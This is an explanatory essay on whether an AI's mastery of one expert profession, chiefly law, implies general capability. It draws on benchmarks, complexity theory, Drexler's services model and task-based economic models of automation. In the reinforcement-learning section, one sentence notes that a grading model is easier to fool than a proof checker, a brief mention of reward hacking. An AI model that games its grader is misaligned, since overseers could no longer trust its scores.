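# Does mastering one expert profession imply broadly general AI capability?

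## The claim and what counts as mastering a profession

Researchers, economists and AI companies disagree about what an AI system's mastery of one expert profession reveals about its other abilities. Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. That same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models, including the two strongest on a general index of AI capability, all performed everyday office tasks below the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

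The claim is roughly that law, medicine and engineering each draw on so many abilities (close reading, planning, judging people, noticing what is missing from a file) that a machine able to do one of them must be generally intelligent. So once machines take over one profession, they will soon take over the rest. People who doubt this tend to think of chess. The machines that became unbeatable at chess could do nothing else, and machines may likewise take over professions one at a time.

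The claim is appealing largely because abilities go together in people. Someone who became a good lawyer could usually have become a decent accountant. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote in 2024 that in the human brain many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. But he was contrasting people with AI systems. Metz (2026) reports in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" because AI systems do some things extremely well and fail badly at others, with little warning of which.

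### Three claims in one

People who argue about whether mastering one profession implies general AI capability often have different claims in mind. The necessity claim is that a system cannot do a demanding profession in full unless it has general capability. The joint-arrival claim is that demanding professions become automatable within a short time of one another. The signal claim is that the automation of one profession is a strong sign that general AI is here or near. Something like the signal claim comes up at every big model launch. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, the newsletter Latent Space reported near-perfect scores in mathematics and puzzle-solving alongside a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that AGI (artificial general intelligence) had arrived.

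General capability here means the ability to do most cognitive work at the level of a competent professional, including work outside the system's special training. Definitions of AGI differ from this. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses the term for an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He notes that this excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. A system could therefore meet his definition and still be unable to practise law.

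The necessity claim is the strongest of the three. If doing law in full requires general capability, then a machine that can do so can also do most other cognitive work. AI should master the other professions soon after, except those, like surgery, that also require manual skill. Mastery of law would therefore be near-conclusive evidence of general AI.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Suppose a company could, if it tried, build a machine that did only law, and likewise for every other profession. The necessity claim would be false, but AI could still master the professions at around the same time, because in practice companies train one model on everything and each new version gets better at law, accounting and medicine at once. Or suppose twenty companies each build a narrow product for a different profession, and all succeed within three years because the chips they use got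 cheap. The joint-arrival claim would be true, but nobody would have general AI, and mastery of the first profession would not have been a sign of it. The signal can also occur without joint arrival, if a general system masters law two decades before robots are good enough for surgery.

The joint-arrival claim can't be tested until "a short time" is defined as a number of years. If AI mastered law and accounting two or three years apart, that would easily fit the claim, but a gap of twenty years would refute it. If the gap were around ten years, both sides would probably say they had been right.

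### How developers train current models

Whether one training process improves everything depends on the process. Developers build current models in two main stages, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, lists both stages among the bets behind the model.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment in a text. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that it would have given the actual continuation a higher probability. Through repetition over a large part of the internet, the model learns grammar, facts, and much of the reasoning that helps with prediction. The text includes contracts, court judgments, medical advice and computer code, so a model that gets better at prediction tends to get better at all of them. Pretraining could therefore help a model master several professions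 at around the same time, even if none of them requires general capability.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model makes many attempts at a problem, the attempts are scored, and training makes the moves behind the high-scoring ones more likely. This works best with a verifiable reward, a training signal that a computer can check, such as a correct proof or code that passes its tests. Metz reports that the method does less well in creative writing, philosophy and some of the sciences, where good and bad are harder to define. Much of law has the same problem, since no program can check whether a client was wise to settle. Developers can pay people to grade such work or have another model do it, but people are slow and a model is easier to fool than a proof checker.

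All this probably makes a system's abilities jagged, meaning uneven relative to people's, with some far above human level and others below it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) stresses the comparison with people, whose abilities are also uneven. A model whose strengths and weaknesses followed the human pattern would therefore count as smooth. The paper describes generality as a floor, a baseline of ability beneath the spikes where a model is strongest. In those terms, making the signal claim means inferring the height of the floor from the height of a spike. Morris and colleagues also conjecture that different or additional pretraining data may smooth a model's profile, while reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards may make it more jagged.

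Particular gaps can close fast. In April 2026, Metz reported that leading systems had failed to master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a test of game-like problems that come without instructions and that untrained people can solve. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on it. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests in which the same model turned in office work that a manager would have rejected or sent back for revision. A model can therefore score very high on a test of coping with novelty and still fail at fairly ordinary work.

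### Five meanings of mastery, in one profession

A job is a bundle of tasks, which are units of work such as drafting a contract clause. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation, and many AI benchmarks draw on it or a similar source. The distinction between tasks and jobs matters because "mastering a profession" can mean passing its exams, solving its hardest problems, doing a representative sample of its tasks, doing the whole job over months, or replacing its workers in the market.

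AI models passed the bar exam, the usual gateway to legal practice in the United States, some time ago. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* points out that this did not displace lawyers. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* put the best model at 88.56% in October 2026. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, and the task ends when the candidate answers. Such exams work for human candidates because a person who can pass usually has the other abilities a junior lawyer needs or will pick them up. Licensing bodies rely on that correlation between abilities, but it is in doubt for machines.

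Solving the hardest problems is an awkward standard for law because success is harder to judge than in mathematics, which has famous open questions and a way to settle whether a proof is right. Law's hardest work might be a constitutional argument that no court has heard, or a bankruptcy with creditors in nine countries, and experts can go on disagreeing about how well someone did it. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes the nearest experiment, which used much easier material. Sixteen law professors wrote 40 contract-law questions of the kind students bring to office hours, answered them, and then compared answers without knowing which came from a machine. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as likely to harm a student's learning, against 12% of their colleagues' answers. That is good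 evidence that models can explain and argue a legal point to a professional standard, even without a verifiable reward, but little evidence of how well they would handle the hardest cases or work with clients.

The most realistic tests on a sample of the profession's tasks come from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI agent (a model that works through many steps using software tools) gets an instruction and a client's documents and must hand in a piece of work for review, much as a junior at a large firm would. Artificial Analysis runs a private version with 120 tasks from 24 practice areas (*Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). Its main score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model satisfies every criterion. This is a harsh measure. If a task had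 20 independent criteria and a model met each with probability 0.95, it would pass the task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 0.99 per criterion, it would pass about 82% of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model can meet nearly all the criteria and still fail most tasks, and how a small further improvement could look like a sudden leap.

It is hard to decide what the sample of tasks should represent. Harvey modelled its tasks on large firms, but a lawyer at a legal aid office does different work, including telling people where to go for help. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the 23 models tested met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services. Choosing which professions to test raises the same problem. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on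 GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing test domains by O*NET's categories, because AI's impact is so uneven, and their own benchmark deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That seems reasonable for following the frontier, but it would be the wrong choice for testing the joint-arrival claim, which depends on the professions where AI lags.

Doing the whole job over months is different again, and none of the legal tests above goes beyond a single assignment. The Argument gives the example of a lawyer about to settle a trust dispute between siblings when the client decides to go to court instead. The lawyer has to drop the plan, keep the goal, rethink the strategy and manage the client at the same time. The closest hint of how models would cope comes from APEX, a set of professional tasks. In early 2026, the best models completed 78% of its legal tasks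 when each was a fixed sequence of steps. In a version where agents had to move between applications and complicated files, the best models succeeded about 25% of the time, rising to 40% with repeated tries. Agents most often failed by losing track of the task as their own work changed their surroundings. Models have improved since then, but months of legal work would test this weakness far more than any single assignment.

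AI can replace professionals more slowly or more quickly than its ability alone would suggest. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, explains that an Illinois statute of 1917 bans corporations from providing legal services to customers, and an older one bars unlicensed people from practising law. These laws would obstruct an AI lawyer however capable it was. Meanwhile, two studies that Kalish cites detected AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without a lawyer, so chatbots that could not run a law practice are already doing some of what lawyers do. Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* reports record employment in 2026 across the whole sector, including support staff. That total may hide weaker hiring for some jobs. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal vacancies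 have fallen by more than 60% since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors has kept growing.

### What would count for and against each claim

The necessity claim is about doing a profession in full, so only the whole job over months can test it. One counterexample would refute it, such as a system that practises law to a professional standard for a year, through changes of plan and difficult clients, but cannot do most other cognitive work competently. Supporting the claim is harder, because if every system that masters a profession also turns out to have general capability, that may only reflect the big companies' choice to build general models. Better support would come from narrow systems that get serious money and data but keep failing because they lack some general ability. A legal agent might fail, for example, because it cannot understand its client's business. The job description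 has to be fixed beforehand, because otherwise a defender of the claim can decide after any success that the profession was not so demanding after all.

The joint-arrival claim is about when AI becomes able to automate each profession, regardless of whether licensing rules allow it. Clustered dates would support the claim, and long gaps would count against it. Until those dates are known, we can only check indirectly, by asking whether AI scores in different professions rise together and whether training in one field helps in another. Scores that rise together aren't enough to establish the claim. If AI starts much further behind in law than in programming, it can improve at the same rate in both and still reach a professional standard in law ten years later.

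The signal claim can be put as a calculation. Write G for "general AI is here or near". Then

odds of G after law falls = odds of G before × P(law falls | G) / P(law falls | not G).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI has broadly general capability. If AI is ten times as likely to master law with that capability as without it, seeing AI master law should raise their estimate to about 71%. If it is only one and a half times as likely, their estimate should rise to 27%, which would change little about what they do. The claim therefore requires a large ratio, which can be estimated by checking how often broad capability soon followed earlier AI achievements.

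The ratio also depends on which profession AI masters. The first will probably be the one best suited to the training methods, with plentiful text and work that is easy to check automatically. AI could well master such a profession without being general, so this would be weaker evidence of general capability than mastering a profession whose work nobody can write a program to check.

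## Whether a profession needs general intelligence: the arguments

If the necessity claim is true, mastery of one demanding profession would nearly guarantee general AI. The oldest argument for the claim grew out of computer science slang. In the 1980s, researchers started to call a problem "AI-complete" if they believed that only a machine with the whole of human intelligence could solve it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term. In a 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming, Erik Mueller explained the idea behind it, which is that if we could solve any one of these problems, we could solve them all. Over the years, people have called vision, driving, translation and language understanding AI-complete.

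### AI-complete problems

The name imitates "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) One example is whether a set of parcels fits into three vans, since a computer can quickly check a packing plan. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a quick procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. The van problem is NP-complete, so anyone who found a quick way to solve it could also quickly work out whether a set of exams fits into a timetable, by turning the exam problem into a van problem with the same answer.

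In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy defined a problem as AI-complete if people can solve it and a quick procedure can convert every other AI problem into it. Law would qualify only if any intellectual task could be turned into legal work. To diagnose a rash, for example, we could invent a malpractice suit that depends on which disease a competent doctor would have recognised, ask the AI lawyer for an opinion on the merits, and read off the diagnosis. But a real lawyer would hire a dermatologist as an expert witness, and an AI lawyer could do the same, so it could be competent at law without being able to diagnose the rash itself.

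The conversion also mustn't do the hard part itself. Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that completeness is meaningless unless the reductions are computationally weaker than the problems they connect. If a procedure designed a bridge and then asked a lawyer to proofread the construction contract, it would technically "reduce" engineering to law, but it wouldn't show that lawyers can do engineering.

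Nobody has proved a reduction of this kind for any profession, and it's hard to see how anyone could. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) explains the obstacle in a related case, an attempted proof that learning to behave like a human is computationally intractable. The attempt relied on an informal idea of the situations people face and what they do in them. Without mathematical definitions of both, a reduction can't be a theorem, though someone could perhaps check it empirically. Law has the same problem, since no one can write down the set of all legal matters and the acceptable ways of handling each.

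Even a proof that a profession is AI-complete would not show that most of its work needs general intelligence. The term is modeled on NP-completeness, which is about the hardest instances of a problem, and commercial software solves large, ordinary instances of NP-complete problems every day. Law could similarly be AI-complete because of a few very hard cases while a limited system handled nearly all the others.

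### Rare cases

Those few cases support a better argument. Someone who practises law or medicine in full has to handle whatever problems people bring, and over a career these can require almost any piece of human knowledge. A dispute over a spoiled batch of cheese may depend on how bacteria grow, and a patient's stomach pains may come from the lead paint he has been sanding off his windows. No one can list such cases in advance, so no one can train a system on them specifically. A system that handles them must be able to make sense of unfamiliar material in general, which means it has general capability or something close to it.

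Parts of this argument appear in *Comments on CAIS*, a 2019 critique of the engineer Eric Drexler's model of AI development. It argues that many complex tasks cannot be split into separate parts. Even writing an essay requires keeping an overall impression in mind, revising it along the way, and drawing on broad background knowledge.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, agrees that a single task may call for very broad knowledge. He writes that translation could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and chemistry. But the task is still bounded, with text as input and output, and a system optimised for translation would use its knowledge of chemistry only to translate. A profession might likewise require a system to have very broad knowledge without requiring it to perform every kind of task. That distinction is harder to maintain than it was in 2019,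 because a language model that knows enough chemistry to translate a textbook can usually answer the exercises too.

A more damaging objection is that the rare-case argument works only if one system must handle every case. Suppose a firm's AI can't handle 2% of its cases, and each of these takes a lawyer ten times as long as an ordinary case. In every hundred cases, the 98 ordinary ones would take a lawyer 98 units of time and the other two would take 20. By handling only the ordinary cases, the AI would take over about 83% of the firm's legal work, measured in lawyers' time, without having general capability.

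For this to work, the system has to recognise which cases to pass on. Drexler suggests that it could ask for advice when it predicts that people would be concerned about something but is unsure whether they would approve. This is easier than solving the case, and family doctors do it whenever they refer a patient to a specialist. But rare cases often look like common ones. The man with lead poisoning complains of stomach pains, and a system that does not ask about his windows will not refer him. The rare-case argument probably depends mainly on how much general understanding it takes to notice such cases.

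A machine may also be able to do a profession's work without general intelligence if people simplify the work. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes a 1958 remark by Friedberg that, for a machine to practise a profession, either we must reduce the work to a science so exact that we can tell the machine precisely what to do, or we must build a machine that can manage without being told. People can partly achieve the first. A firm can take only uncontested divorces, and a legislature can simplify probate until a form covers most estates. Someone who holds that a profession requires general intelligence can fairly answer that this is no longer the full profession. But then the claim is true partly by definition, and is a poor guide to when lawyers will lose work.

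### Understanding people and taking responsibility

A lot of professional work consists of finding out what someone wants, which may differ from what they ask for. A client who says she wants to win may want an apology. Since people can care about anything, a system that understood clients well would have to understand most of what matters in human life, which would make it fairly general.

Drexler thinks machines could learn from text to predict much of what people approve of, since news, novels, advice columns and legal records describe what people do and what others think of it. He admits that the criteria for approval may be simple enough for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. His proposal also supports much of the case that a profession needs general intelligence, because a system that can predict human approval across most of life is hardly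 narrow, even if it has no goals of its own.

People also expect professionals to answer for their work. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* notes that lawyers are liable for malpractice, and describes a case where no lawyer was responsible for the advice. The insurer Nippon Life defeated two frivolous lawsuits by someone who had relied on ChatGPT, then sued OpenAI in March 2026 for, among other things, practising law without a licence. It seeks $10 million in punitive damages. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Engstrom defends the rule that only lawyers may practise law as a way to keep bad advice from the public, though he adds that licensing can also prop up a profession's earnings.

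The need for someone to be responsible may keep people in the professions for a long time, but it only weakly supports the claim that a profession needs general intelligence. A court cannot disbar a machine, however general its abilities, and an insurer or a supervising lawyer could take responsibility for a narrow one. Responsible conduct, such as checking one's own work and telling clients things they would rather not hear, is the relevant part, because it requires abilities that a system may or may not have.

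### Buying skill

Chollet makes the main argument on the other side. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he denies that skill at any one task is evidence of it. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

His reason is that developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge by hand, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. To show how little intelligence the second method needs, Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with the right action for each, and handles every new situation by looking up the most similar one. The program barely generalises, yet it could master any video game if it stored enough situations with small enough differences between them.

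Inferring intelligence from skill works for people because no one is born knowing chess. A strong human player must have learned it through a general ability that could have been used to learn something else. A machine may have acquired the skill in another way. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed what chess demands, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and Douglas Hofstadter later guessed that a program able to beat anyone would have to be generally intelligent. Chollet replies that chess does involve these abilities "in humans". He concludes that skill at a single task proves intelligence only if the task is itself to learn a broad range of new skills.

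If that applies to law as it does to chess, the claim that a profession needs general intelligence is false. But learning a skill from data requires examples that densely cover the possible situations, which Chollet himself calls impractical for valuable real-world applications. He cites a finding that 30 million training situations were too few for a deep learning model to learn to drive by plain imitation. The method can leave weaknesses even in games. OpenAI's system Five, trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, beat top players, but within days of its public release, people who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

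A chess program can generate training data by playing itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won. Developers can't generate divorce cases this way. The existing files are mostly confidential and leave out much of what passed between lawyer and client, and it may take years to learn whether the advice was good. When developers can't get enough data to train a skill directly, the system has to generalise from what it has. For chess, Chollet's argument defeats the claim that expert skill requires general intelligence, but it gives that claim some support in professions with poor data. The support is limited because a system could generalise very well within law and still be useless at accounting.

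Chollet's ideas have also been tested. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar settings, and in April 2026, as Metz reported, he still held that AI had "a lot of different skills" and no general intelligence. In September, GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's models had reached only 7.78% in July, and by November models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The number of actions matters because it measures how much experience a player needs. However, Astra's score depended on OpenAI's own software for preserving the model's reasoning between moves. It scored 62.7% in a plainer setup, where it could keep only the notes it chose to write.

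It is now hard to argue that the best models only look up stored answers, but it is less clear how far their ability to learn extends. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations lack. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar objection to Chollet's whole approach, that such a test may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet was also cautious about the first version, writing in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025) that passing it shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" (some ability to solve unfamiliar problems) but very little about how close a system is to human level. Efficient learning of small games is better evidence of generality than a bar exam result, but it is still very different from learning a new client's business.

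### Moravec's paradox

How hard a task is for people is a bad guide to how much intelligence a machine needs to do it. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old were difficult or impossible for them. A common explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over many millions of years and so feel effortless to us, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and we find it hard. The necessity claim gets some of its appeal from the word "demanding", which describes difficulty for people. Law takes years of study and most people could not do it, but that doesn't show that a machine would need a great deal of intelligence to do it.

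This weakens the inference that a task needs general intelligence because people find it hard. It also suggests that the obstacle to AI mastering a profession may be something no one thinks to put in the exam. Metz describes a Sri Lankan engineer who asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away, given that he needed to take his car there. They told him to walk. Developers have since fixed many such errors, but a law firm would still worry about new ones, because clients seldom mention what they think is obvious.

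The paradox doesn't clearly favour either side. It suggests that the impressive parts of law are easier to automate than we would expect, and the unimpressive parts harder. If those unimpressive parts rest on common sense, a very general ability, then the necessity claim could be true for reasons that have little to do with the skills people admire in lawyers.

### Separate services and court documents

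Drexler's report gives the most developed account of how AI could take over professions without any one machine being generally intelligent. He expects AI to arrive as many services that each perform a bounded task, with some coordinating the others. A legal practice might use one service to search case law, another to draft, and a third to predict how a judge will react, and none of them would need to be good at anything else.

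When a case calls for something that none of the services can do, Drexler would have the system develop a new service, which is itself a service that AI can increasingly perform. He defines general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that definition, the collection of services that practises law has general capability, even though no individual service does. His model is therefore less of a counterexample to the necessity claim than it first appears. It shows how a profession might do without a single general agent, but someone who thinks law requires general capability could accept nearly everything he says.

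*Comments on CAIS* questions whether Drexler's AI services would stay separate. It argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks, so if many services need the same faculties, combining them in one system should be more efficient. Drexler thinks that treating general ability as the property of a single agent neither simplifies nor explains it. But he allows for a lot of sharing between specialised parts. For example, a module for translating chemistry textbooks could draw on one trained on mathematics.

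AI development has gone against the more fragmented version of Drexler's picture. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written about four years later, argues that his report missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that each task in the economy would have its own new model, though according to the post Drexler may not have intended this. A commenter on the post goes further and sees a trend towards one huge unified system.

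Despite its objections to Drexler, *Comments on CAIS* is sympathetic to his expectation that AI will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. Deep learning might keep succeeding wherever data are plentiful without ever producing general reasoning. The paper suggests that a system could then learn from court documents to imitate lawyers "well enough to replace them in most cases", without understanding law as people do. This is compatible with the rare-case argument, since "most cases" leaves out the rare ones.

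AI-generated lawsuits offer something like a partial test. MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) quotes a judge who finds that pleadings have become better drafted, but reports that AI doesn't seem to be improving people's chances of winning. One possible explanation is that these litigants were losing for reasons other than poor drafting. Court documents contain little about whether to sue, what evidence to collect or when to settle, so a system that learned only from them would learn to draft but miss much of the judgment those decisions require.

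But the people who bring cases may also have changed. Researchers who studied the growth in AI-written filings by people without a lawyer suggest that AI may be leading some people to sue who otherwise would not have, or persuading others to drop their lawyers, according to Georgetown Law. If many of the newcomers have weak cases, win rates could stay flat even while AI helps each of them. The chatbots involved also learned from far more than court documents, so no one has yet tried using one trained on court documents alone.

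### One model doing many jobs

Developers now sell the same model for many kinds of work. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as the leader in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Supporters of the necessity claim can argue that this is what we should expect if professions require general intelligence, since the systems that get furthest in law are general. Sceptics answer that developers build general models because selling one model to both lawyers and programmers costs less than building two, and that the model's programming ability may contribute nothing to its legal work.

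To decide between these arguments, we need to know how much a model's other abilities contribute to its professional work. Suppose a developer removed a model's abilities in biology and bookkeeping. Its breadth would be a by-product if its legal work stayed just as good, but a large decline would count against the sceptic's view. Experiments on transfer (improvement in one field caused by training in another) come closest to this test.

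The shortage of data suggests a position between the two. There is too little recorded legal work to train a model to practice law from scratch, so developers also train it on other kinds of writing. General training would then be necessary for law in practice, though not in principle, and the degree of need would depend on how much the missing data costs. General training should matter less for reading X-rays than for family law, because hospitals hold large archives of X-rays with radiologists' reports attached. Developers can also reduce the need for it by paying enough lawyers to write and grade practice cases, which would give a model some of the skill it would otherwise have to get from general ability.

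## How progress on tasks becomes automation of jobs: economic models

Professions could become automatable at around the same time even if they have no ability in common. Economists often model a job as a list of tasks that all have to be done, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls a Leontief production function. In this model, any task that AI can't do is a bottleneck task, and the job stays with people until AI can do it.

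### Twenty tasks

Suppose every job has 20 tasks, drawn at random from all the tasks in the economy, and AI can do 90% of those tasks. The chance that it can do all 20 in a given job is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%. The arithmetic is the same as for a legal task with 20 criteria. The table covers other levels of AI ability and jobs with fewer or more tasks.

| Tasks AI can do | 5-task jobs fully doable | 20-task jobs fully doable | 40-task jobs fully doable |
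|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 67% |

If AI takes over tasks at a steady pace and needs 50 years to learn them all, the middle 80% of tasks are automated over 40 years. The middle 80% of the 20-task jobs are automated in about five, between years 45 and 50, because a job has to wait for its last task, and the last of 20 random tasks nearly always comes late. Many jobs can therefore be automated close together without any speedup in AI's progress on tasks. In year 40, AI would do 80% of tasks but only 1% of jobs, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the professions were safe. An observer in year 50 might wrongly conclude that AI had just become generally intelligent.

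The result depends heavily on the steady pace, though. If the share of tasks AI can't do instead halves every five years, the last few tasks take much longer, and the middle 80% of jobs are automated over about 22 years, which is long enough to refute the joint-arrival claim. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a reason to expect an even slower pace. In its model, AI improves with data, and even when the economy ends up fully automated, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks only as a power of time. If that share were proportional to one divided by the number of years elapsed, and 10% of jobs had been automated by year 10, automation would not reach 90% of jobs until about year 207.

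The number of tasks in a job also matters. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Alex Imas's newsletter, contrasts long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive, with management consultants, who have at least seven or eight distinct tasks. The truck driver may be at greater risk even though AI can already help with more of the consultant's work. But the count is somewhat arbitrary, since "advise the client" could be one task or ten. If we split it into ten, AI will probably become able to do most of them at about the same time, so we shouldn't treat them as independent.

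Independence is the weakest assumption here. If AI can do 90% of tasks, it could do anywhere from none to 90% of jobs in full. It could do none if every job contains exactly two tasks it can't do, and 90% if all the tasks it can't do belong to the same tenth of jobs.

### One shared obstacle or many separate ones

Suppose every job also needs one ability that AI lacks. The usual candidate is learning on the job, or continual learning. Over several months, a new lawyer learns which judge dislikes long briefs and which client reads only the first page, and adapts to them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of this ability "a huge bottleneck" in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him, while Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was more optimistic.

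If jobs share a required ability that AI lacks, AI can't do any of them until it gains that ability, however well it does everything else. Suppose each job also has 20 other tasks. If AI can do 95% of those other tasks when it gains the shared ability, 36% of the jobs become doable at once, and if it can do 99%, 82% do. So the longer the shared ability takes to arrive, the more jobs become doable at once when it does. The joint-arrival claim would then be true, and the first profession to be automated would be a strong signal, because the ability that made it possible would also make it possible to automate many of the others.

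The jump would be smaller if the ability came by degrees. In a December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel expected developers to get some initial traction on continual learning and then to need perhaps another five to ten years to reach human level. Jobs that need only a little of it would fall early in that period and the rest later. (Training experiments give some evidence on how well models learn from experience.)

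Shared obstacles can also be mundane. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick describes how poor image generation held back AI-made slides and other visual documents until Google released a much better image model in late 2025. He borrows a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, "reverse salient", for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Other obstacles are specific to one kind of work. Mollick cites a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced 12 systematic medical reviews in two days, a task that would traditionally take about 12 work-years. The system still needed a person, partly because it couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data.

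If each profession's hardest task is different, professions are automated one at a time. Litigation might have to wait for AI that can judge how a witness will hold up under questioning, and auditing for AI that can notice when an invoice was never filed. The gap between the two would depend on when AI gained each ability, so the automation of auditing would reveal little about litigation. This repeats the chess pattern, and it could occur with the same average task scores as the other two cases.

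*Workflows and Automation*, by the economist Philip Trammell, models an intermediate case in which tasks are separate but practice at one helps with another. A programmer might spend four hours a day writing code and four debugging it. If AI writes the code, and the programmer debugs unfamiliar code half as fast, debugging takes all eight hours and AI saves no time. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes Trammell's conclusion that automating the second half of a job should matter much more than automating the first. He adds that if machines learn from their own and each other's experience, automating two jobs will have more than twice the impact of automating one. That would link the automation of different professions somewhat, even if they shared no bottleneck at the start.

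### One weak step

In all these examples AI either can or can't do a task. In reality it does many tasks fairly well, and one poor step can ruin the result. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model of this after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of components. He gives the worker on each task a quality q, which is the share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's efforts on average. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless, or work that always costs it 5% of its value. Leaving out capital,

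expected output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB,

where n is the number of tasks and B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly.

Because the qualities of the steps multiply, improving one step adds more value when the others are good. In a product with 20 steps, raising the quality of the worst step from 0.5 to 0.99 adds about 7% of the product's maximum value if the other 19 have a quality of 0.9, but 40% if they have a quality of 0.99. A modest improvement to the last weak step can therefore look like a breakthrough.

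Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so a restaurant can't substitute two mediocre chefs for one good one. This assumption is less true of AI than of people, because a firm can run a model fifty times and keep the best answer, as long as it can tell which answer is best. It can often test code, but it can't test advice on whether to settle a lawsuit, so the O-ring model probably describes law better than programming.

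*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds machines and a worker with limited time. Suppose a lawyer has eight hours for four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the hours she spends on it. If two hours produce a quality of 1, output, which is the product of the four qualities, is also 1. If a machine takes over two of the tasks at a quality of 0.8, she can spend four hours on each of the other two. Their quality doubles, and output rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 2.56. Even a machine with a quality of 0.5, half of hers before automation, would leave output unchanged. Gans and Goldfarb call this effect of reallocating her time the focus mechanism, and it means that partial automation can raise a worker's income.

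The same arithmetic makes the last task hard to automate. Once machines do three of the four tasks, the worker spends her whole day on the fourth and does it four times as well as when she did all four. A machine could replace her without any loss of output only if it did the task equally well. The fourfold gain is surely too high, since doubling the time a lawyer spends on a piece of advice rarely makes it twice as good.

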